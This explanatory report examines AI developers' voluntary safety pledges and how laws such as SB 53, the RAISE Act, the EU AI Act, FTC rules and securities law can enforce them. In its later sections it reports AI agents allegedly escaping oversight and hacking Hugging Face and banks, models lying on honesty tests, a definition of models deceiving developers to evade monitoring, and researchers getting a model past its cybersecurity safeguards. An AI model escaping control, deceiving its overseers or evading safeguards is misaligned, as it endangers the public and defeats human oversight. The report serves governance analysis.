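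Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, defends the change in *responsible scaling policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset and pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself "to the mast". If people misunderstood the pledge, Anthropic could have corrected them at any time in the two and a half years before it dropped the pledge. It benefited from the misunderstanding during that time, because a firm promise to pause impresses customers and recruits more than a conditional one.

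GovAI reacted badly to the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. Its writers still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a dramatic public signal, and far less attention will follow if Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that finds the danger too high and releases the model anyway. The writers worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise but not the new reports.

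On balance, though, they prefer an honest policy to one that Anthropic would not have followed. They had already thought the company was unlikely to pause.

The critics' best point is that Anthropic gave up more than its own argument required. A company that fears falling behind can still promise a minimum number of safety staff, or a board vote before releasing a model above a certain level. Neither promise would slow it much in a race. And if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push for regulation harder than it did in early 2026.

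In November, less than nine months after withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic determined that it had met its threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Under the old policy, such a finding would probably have required Anthropic to have security against leading states, pause, or openly decide to use the exception.

### Why would each company release?

Kaplan's argument describes a familiar problem in game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Suppose that two companies have each trained a risky model and must decide whether to release it. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one of them:

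| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company releases | 4 | 1 |

If the rival holds back, the company gets 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back, so it releases. If the rival releases, the company gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding back, so it still releases. The rival reasons the same way. Both release and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

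Good intentions announced in advance do not change this, because each company still does better by breaking its word. A penalty does. Suppose that any company that releases loses 2:

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company releases | 2 | −1 |

Whatever its rival does, each company now does better by holding back, since 3 is more than 2 and 0 is more than −1. Both companies therefore hold back and get 3 each, and neither incurs the penalty. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 would be enough, because releasing never gains a company more than 1 before the penalty.

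A conditional promise can sometimes have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose company A promises to hold back as long as company B does, and to release as soon as it finds that B has not held back. If A is sure to notice in time, B would get only 1 by releasing, so it prefers to hold back and get 3. But if A cannot see what B is doing, B can secretly release the model or use it internally, and get 4.

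Most real cases fall in between. If A has a chance *p* of noticing in time, B can expect 4 − 3*p* from cheating, which is less than 3 only if *p* is above one third. If B had more to gain from cheating, A would need a better chance of noticing in time to deter it.

One weakness of Anthropic's conditional promises is that they depend on competitors' unreleased models, which competitors keep secret. Two companies with the same policy could both want to hold back a model but release it anyway, because neither knew that the other wanted to hold back too. The promises would be more effective if outside evaluators could tell each company what the other was doing.

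It also matters whether companies release out of greed or fear. If a company cared enough about the harm that releasing alone was worth only 2 to it, it would hold back when it was sure its rival would too, since that outcome is worth 3. It would still release if it expected its rival to, because releasing would then be worth 1 and holding back 0. Two such companies need reassurance about each other but no penalty for releasing. Anthropic presents itself as this kind of company. Even if it is, reassurance will not be enough if any of its competitors is not.

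The example leaves out a lot, including the fact that companies face the same choice with every new model. A company that cheats gains 1 this time but may lose 2 in each later round if its rival stops trusting it. The risk of those losses encourages companies to keep their promises, unless they believe that the next model could decide the whole race.

### Does restraint spread?

Amodei's answer to this pessimistic view is the "race to the top", which *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) summarises as the idea that a safety-focused company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry. In the example, this adds a reward for holding back. If customers, employees and investors prefer the careful company strongly enough, it no longer loses by being careful, and its competitors have to copy it.

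Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, and GovAI counts 11 others that have adopted similar ones. These documents helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. In September 2026, OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but the terms it agreed to in November were narrower.

But companies have mostly copied documents and procedures, which are a small sacrifice compared with a delay. In February, according to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow AI development without regulators. Nine months later, Anthropic did delay a model on its own. It had clarified in April that its policy left it free to pause whenever it saw fit. Nobody can hold a company to an optional pause, but the delay still set a more demanding example than another policy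 document would have.

No other large developer is known to have postponed training in response to Anthropic's delay. Anthropic announced the delay on the last day of November, so it is too early to tell whether competitors will follow. Google released Gemini 4 Neon that month, but without knowing about the delay. A fairer test will be whether any developer delays a model in the first months of 2027.

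Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic had gone public 11 days earlier at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and a 7% rise from that valuation would be worth about $105 billion. The rise fits Amodei's argument, because in a simple race a company that announces a delay should lose value.

However, one morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption, though the company had not confirmed this. Investors may also have concluded that a company able to wait six weeks must be comfortably ahead, or that the delay was too short to matter. If the delay cost Anthropic nothing, competitors could easily afford to copy it, but it would also be little evidence of what the company would do when restraint was expensive.

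### "Not a safe AI company"

Critics believe Anthropic's presence at the frontier mostly speeds up the race. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff.

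Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that the signatories include safety researchers, open-source advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. The physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, both signed. At least 80 people had signed by the first day. More than 1,000 had signed by later in November, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

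The organisers make three main charges:

- **Anthropic sells investors the danger it warns about.** Its share prospectus describes a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude helps to build the next, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports. This charge is well supported, because Anthropic published both the warning and the sales pitch.
- **It weakened its safety pledges.** This is true of the pledge to pause. The statement says Anthropic did it "quietly", which is unfair about the February change, since the company announced it and explained its reasons at length.
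- **It lobbied for rules that suited it.** The organisers allege that Anthropic tried to weaken AI safety bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. Asking for changes to a bill can make it worse or better, so this charge depends on what exactly the company asked for.

The statement complains that Anthropic alone uses safety as a selling point. It does not claim that Anthropic is more dangerous than its competitors, and both scorecards put the company at or near the top. A reader could accept all three charges and still think Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, Google or xAI.

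Another reason to scrutinise praise for Anthropic is the Center for AI Safety's claim that researchers are reluctant to criticise the company's leaders because those leaders are nearly the only funders of AI safety organisations. The funding claim is probably exaggerated, since METR and others have many donors. But the founders have pledged most of their very valuable shares to charity, so more researchers are likely to hope for their money.

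Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei's essay of 30 November, published 12 days after the statement, came closest to a reply. Nolan presents the essay's proposed limit on using new models to build their successors as a response to some of these concerns, but the essay did not restore the pledge to pause.

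### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried to regulate themselves for much longer. After a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, chemical companies adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members of the American trade association had to accept principles and codes of practice on pollution, accidents and dealing with the public.

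In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (*Academy of Management Journal*, 2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Members did not improve faster than other chemical companies and, if anything, improved more slowly. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable non-members' plants.

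This is probably because the programme had no real penalties in those years. A company could join, benefit from the industry's better reputation and do little. The trade association later required members to be certified by outside auditors, so these results apply to the early programme. AI pledges most resemble that early version.

American nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends teams that include engineers from other companies' plants to inspect each plant for days at a time, and it grades the plant on what they find. The grades are not public, but the chief executives see how they compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

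Joseph Rees describes how this worked in his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Each operator knew that one more serious accident anywhere might turn the public against all of them, so they had a strong reason to press the worst performers to improve. But pressure from other companies was not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The owner's board took the institute's complaints much more seriously after the government regulator shut the plant in 1987, having learned that operators were sleeping on duty.

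The evidence for the nuclear programme is less rigorous than the evidence against Responsible Care. Rees studied one institution closely, and plants were becoming safer under government regulation at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the inspections. But the contrast between the two programmes fits the example of the two companies, because nuclear operators could see what the others were doing and bad performers faced consequences.

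AI companies have so far built something closer to early Responsible Care. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments as having the weakest institutional design. He rates the American regulator of medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because it can inspect the evidence and order a recall. The ratings are his own, and he warns that others might disagree with some of them.

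AI companies would find it hard to copy the nuclear inspections. In the 1980s, most American power companies were regional monopolies and could show one another their mistakes without losing customers. A Google engineer who spent a week inspecting Anthropic's training systems would learn what Anthropic most wants to hide from Google. AI companies would probably have to use inspectors who work for none of them, and agree in advance what happens to a company that fails an inspection.

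## Can anyone punish a broken promise?

Breaking a voluntary promise is not illegal in itself, and the White House Accord contains no penalty for it. A promise can still gain legal force in other ways. A statute may order companies to follow the policies they publish, a consumer protection agency may treat a broken promise as deception, and investors may sue if a false statement led them to buy shares. These are the main laws:

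| Law | Whom it covers | What counts as a breach | Who can act | Maximum penalty | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publishing no framework, not following it, making false statements, not reporting serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | No penalty publicly known |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same, with faster incident reports | State attorney general | $1 million, rising to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
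| EU AI Act | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU | Not assessing and reducing severe risks, or not cooperating with the Commission | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Most businesses | Deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly | Federal Trade Commission | Usually no fine for a first deception; about $53,000 per violation of a later order | Investigation under way |
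| California's Unfair Competition Law | Businesses operating in California | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent practices | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | Lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Federal securities law | Companies that sell shares | False or misleading statements that matter to investors | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Investors' losses, plus penalties | Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November 2026 |

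### What does California's SB 53 enforce?

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The law covers companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the text in AGORA's public database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

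The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages the risks of internal use. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a new model. In 2025, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model. A similar delay could now bring a penalty, though Google might argue that an experimental release falls under the law's exemption for models shared mainly for development or evaluation.

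If a company promises in its framework to run a certain test before release and then skips it, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. Nobody else can sue for that penalty, so a watchdog that discovers a breach has to persuade the attorney general to act.

The law also bans a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, about catastrophic risk from its models, or about how it manages that risk. Because the ban covers statements about risk, it also applies to claims in blog posts and in voluntary policies outside the legal framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

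Companies must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm generally has to come from a catastrophe involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face, probably the best-known AI incident of the year, seems to meet neither condition.

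It might still qualify under another part of the definition, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company could dispute almost every term in this part of the definition.

### Who can report a breach under SB 53?

SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

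Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously, update them every month on the investigation, and share the reports with directors and officers at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or officer, the company does not have to share it with that person. Anthropic had voluntarily promised its staff some of these protections, which are now required of its competitors too.

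SB 53's whistleblower protection may not cover an engineer who notices colleagues breaking Anthropic's 14-day wait. California's general whistleblower law protects other staff who report violations of law, but the wait is a voluntary trial, and breaking it may not violate any law. SB 53 also does not protect telling a journalist.

According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators softened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excluding contractors from the whistleblower protection and adding the good-faith exemption. Excluding contractors is a pity, because AI companies often hire outside firms to test their models and safeguards.

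### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The first public dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* confirms part of the accusation, describing GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. It also lists safeguards the company did apply. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used classifiers to send suspicious traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model.

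Those safeguards protect against misuse by customers. The Midas Project argued that a High rating in cybersecurity should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on its tests and the judgement of its internal Safety Advisory Group. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

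The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the world on tests of completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, OpenAI also conceded in its safety report that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which made the accusation, but two other commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, also concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

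The critics seem to have the stronger argument, though a court would not necessarily find a violation. If OpenAI believed its framework was unclear, it could have amended the framework before the release instead of explaining it in a report on the model that complied only under the more lenient reading.

SB 53 would require a civil case, so the attorney general's lawyers would not have to meet the criminal standard of proof. They would still need to establish several facts:

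1. **The law covered the model.** They would need the amount of computing power used to train it, including any earlier model it was built on.
2. **The promise was binding.** They would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document OpenAI had published to satisfy SB 53 at the time.
3. **The promise meant what the critics say.** Drafts and emails might show how OpenAI's staff read the clause before they had a model to release.
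4. **The safeguards were missing.** Technical records would show which protections against misalignment were running on the day of release.
5. **The exception did not apply.** If a court accepted OpenAI's reading, the lawyers would need the full autonomy results and any disagreement within the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI holds most of this evidence. SB 53 helps a little by requiring companies to keep unredacted versions of their safety documents for five years. The law's good-faith exemption would not necessarily protect OpenAI, because it applies to false statements, and a company that sincerely misreads its framework can still violate the law by failing to follow it. The penalty depends on how serious the violation is.

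When Nolan asked, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No SB 53 case over the release is publicly known. Even a successful case might not hurt OpenAI much. Gallagher notes that the company was then valued at $730 billion, so a $1 million penalty would be like a one-dollar fine for someone with $730,000 in savings. A public finding that OpenAI had broken its word would probably matter more to its customers.

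### Other disputed releases

A promise with a numerical limit would be easier to enforce. In August 2025, xAI's framework barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but the same release in 2026 would leave much less room for dispute than GPT-5.3-Codex did.

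Google's case, from February 2026, concerns the duty to publish a risk summary with each new model. Google released an improved version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new safety evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the release, Google published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think users had been using that model all along. Google could settle this quickly from its internal records, but outsiders can only infer it from the scores and dates.

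Critics accused OpenAI of a second breach after the Hugging Face attack in July. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model involved appeared to have already reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. That level calls for safeguards during development, and OpenAI did not say that Astra might be at that level until about two weeks later.

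SB 53 could cover a breach like this even though no customer had the model, because the law requires frameworks to address internal use. But the attorney general would have to prove that OpenAI misapplied its own definition to a model that outsiders could not test.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish a safety framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

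The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It would have banned a developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer's framework allowed its release. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's and removed the ban, along with other provisions.

Illinois's SB 315 adds regular audits from 2028, which could find a skipped test that no employee reported. Enforcement under the other two state laws depends on the attorney general learning of a breach.

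But like the Accord's auditors, someone auditing a developer's own framework can only report whether the company met a standard it set for itself. Gallagher prefers the American accounting model, in which an independent board overseen by a federal regulator writes the standards.

### When does a broken promise count as deception?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a broken promise without a special AI law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that would affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone.

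Suppose a company advertises that it monitors every AI agent around the clock, but its staff regularly switch the monitoring off. The FTC would have a good case, because a customer might well have chosen the product based on that claim. The case would be weaker if the claim appeared only deep in a safety framework that few customers read. A statement such as "we take safety seriously" is probably too vague to be false.

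A company also does not deceive anyone simply by changing its mind. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so the FTC would find it hard to show that the company misled anyone about the pledge after that. The FTC could still ask whether Anthropic's earlier publicity had made the pledge sound firmer than it was.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It normally seeks an order forbidding further deception, and each violation of that order can then cost about $53,000. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. A company already under an order therefore risks much more than one breaking its first promise.

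The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. An FTC official told ABC News that the investigation concerned possible unfair or deceptive practices and harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

On 14 October, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for information of more than 50 pages each. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The request for marketing material matters because a deception case depends on comparing what a company told customers with what it did. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from unnamed Anthropic executives. The FTC had made similar demands of people at other AI companies.

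The investigation also includes the evaluator METR. METR has seen material that companies redacted from its public reports, so its files could help the FTC check those companies' claims. But a company may become more reluctant to admit evaluators if it expects their notes to reach a regulator.

By 4 November, the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had set no public date for the testimony. In September, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had rejected the possible defence that the chatbots acted on their own. He said that logs showed them following instructions and that companies must answer for harm done by their chatbots.

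### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California has gone further than the FTC. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

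The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. California also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

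These are allegations, and OpenAI has contested how the suit presents them. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI company had identified, and he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

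Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments, and that he is also seeking $2,500 per violation. At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53, and a company can commit many violations with the same misleading claim. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

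The suit also shows how hard it is to get the facts. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would keep doing so. If a state with subpoena powers had to sue without basic details, a watchdog group has little chance of proving a breach by reading system cards.

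California may also be able to act against OpenAI by enforcing a binding agreement that Attorney General Rob Bonta signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. OpenAI could not rewrite the agreement alone, whereas it can rewrite its own framework. But the state had this leverage only because OpenAI needed its approval to restructure.

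Other states are using consumer law too, though mostly over harm to people who talk to ChatGPT. Florida's suit, filed in June, seeks up to $10,000 per violation of the state's deceptive practices law, according to PPC Land (2026). These cases could make companies more careful about advertising their products as safe, but they do little to settle whether anyone can enforce a capability threshold.

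### What can Anthropic's investors do?

When Anthropic listed its shares, investors became another group that could sue over its safety statements. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares covered by the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, can sue if that document contained a false statement or misleading omission about something important. They do not have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive them. They can also sue its directors and the banks that handled the sale, who can defend themselves by showing that they checked the facts with reasonable care.

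This gives lawyers, directors and bankers a reason to examine claims that only the safety team might otherwise have checked. In November, for example, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met its threshold for automated research. The earlier version said that it might soon do so. American courts have let investors sue companies that described a problem as only a possibility after it had happened. Anthropic updated the wording before its shares began trading, so the investors who bought them had the newer statement.

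A federal statute normally protects companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that include suitable warnings, but it does not cover initial public offerings, so predictions carry more legal risk there than they do later. Opinions can also lead to lawsuits. Since the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision in 2015, investors have been able to sue over an honestly held opinion if the company misled them by leaving out facts about the basis for that opinion. The statement "We believe our safeguards are robust" could therefore expose Anthropic to a lawsuit if it had omitted serious test failures that undermined the claim.

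Anthropic also used the prospectus to warn investors. Infobae reports that the company expected continued disproportionate scrutiny from the government and said the FTC investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. Such warnings inform the public, but they also make it harder for shareholders to claim later that they weren't told about the risks.

For statements made after the listing, investors would mainly rely on Rule 10b-5, a general ban on securities fraud. They would have to show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the statement caused their loss. In 2024, Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to pay $350 million to settle a case in which investors said it had hidden a security flaw in its Google+ social network. A developer that concealed the theft of model weights might face a similar claim.

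A company does not automatically commit securities fraud by breaking its own policy. In a 2017 case against Hewlett-Packard, a federal appeals court ruled that the company's ethics code stated aspirations and did not guarantee that its chief executive would obey it. A safety framework is more specific than most ethics codes, but phrases such as "we aim to" and "not hard commitments" would help a company make the same argument.

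Securities law also bases damages on investors' losses rather than on the danger a broken safety promise creates. If someone buys a share for $100 in the offering and it is worth $80 when they sue over a false safety claim, they may recover up to $20, unless the company can show that something else caused the fall. If Anthropic broke a safety promise and the shares rose because it released a model sooner, investors would have no loss to recover. The people endangered by the release could not use this law unless they also owned shares.

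### How can a company avoid a breach?

Most of these laws punish a company for departing from what it said. Suppose one developer promises to stop work whenever a model passes a threshold, and a second promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release equally dangerous models after a brief discussion, the first could owe $1 million under SB 53 and the second nothing. The first company's lawyers will probably advise it to make its promise as vague as the second's.

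Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. If that is right, Anthropic put its detailed promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the law does not directly enforce.

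Gallagher goes a little too far in treating the voluntary policy as having no legal force. If Anthropic falsely claimed to be following it, Anthropic could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the company could openly depart from the policy without breaking that ban.

A company can also rewrite its legal framework. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and a justification within 30 days, but nobody has to accept the justification. Read literally, the law would even let a company change a rule and release a model under the new version before publishing the change, although the required summary of the model's risk assessment might reveal the change sooner. Rewriting the disputed clause before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex would have made OpenAI's defence much easier without making the model any safer.

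Penalties can also discourage companies from admitting how dangerous a model is. Anthropic already felt that pressure under its old policy, although Karnofsky does not think it gave in. A fine for breaking the promises attached to a threshold would add to that pressure, at least while the company itself judges whether its model has crossed the threshold.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that SB 53 is better for not prescribing technical standards, because AI changes too fast for legislators to choose the right ones. He is probably right about detailed tests. But legislators wouldn't need to know anything about training models to set a few simple limits on how companies rewrite their own safety rules. For example, they could make a company publish any weaker rule 30 days before relying on it.

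### Which rules set a minimum of their own?

SB 53 requires large developers to publish risk summaries with new models, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers, whatever their own frameworks say. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The law does not set a level of danger above which a company must keep a model from the public.

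Older laws can apply to dangerous conduct even if a company has promised nothing. California's nuisance claim is that OpenAI's testing itself endangers the public, so OpenAI could not defeat it by deleting an old safety pledge. Arizona has opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI and other companies over reports that AI agents got into banks, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, citing Reuters. But these laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong, and it is unclear how well criminal offences that depend on a person's intent fit an attack no employee ordered.

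The EU AI Act comes closest to a minimum standard for the models themselves. It covers general-purpose models placed on the European market, with the strictest duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. Under Article 55, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, and it cannot remove these duties by editing its own framework.

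The accompanying Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. It gives companies a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it that year. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce the model's risks, restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, that would be $600 million, 600 times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53. By early December, the Commission had held these powers for only four months, which is little time to investigate a frontier developer and impose a fine.

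Even the EU's minimum leaves a lot to the companies. Under the Code, a signatory should go ahead with a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable, by criteria it writes itself. The Act applies most clearly to models on the European market, and less clearly to a model that a company uses only in its own American offices. Where the Act does apply, the Commission can decide that a company's criteria are too weak and demand more. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can enforce a weak framework but cannot order the company to write a better one.

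## Are voluntary measures the most concrete safeguards in place?

The case that voluntary measures are the most concrete safeguards rests mostly on restricted access. When Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, the restriction covered a named model, took effect immediately and was easy for outsiders to see. It also needed no new law. At the time, the European Commission could not yet enforce the EU AI Act against developers, and California's SB 53 gave nobody the power to block a release.

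Developers tend to claim less than this for voluntary measures. Amodei bases his hopes for a "race to the top" largely on recruitment. When new employees have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. But in the same essay, quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wrote, "No one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." His reason is that a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

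Events in June 2026 provide a good test of the modest claim that voluntary measures are more specific and immediate than anything governments have done. That month, the American government acted against the same family of models that Anthropic had been restricting voluntarily.

### The executive order of 2 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an order that told several agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is over the threshold and therefore counts as a "covered frontier model".

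The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, let the government examine the model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump added that this part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model.

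The length of the review had been in dispute. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

Amodei thought the order was too weak. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), published on 10 June, reports that he wanted mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Two days later, the government blocked his company's newest models under a different law and without the process he wanted.

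### How Fable 5 went offline

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals on its own staff.

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

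According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. The company later learned that the concern arose because researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

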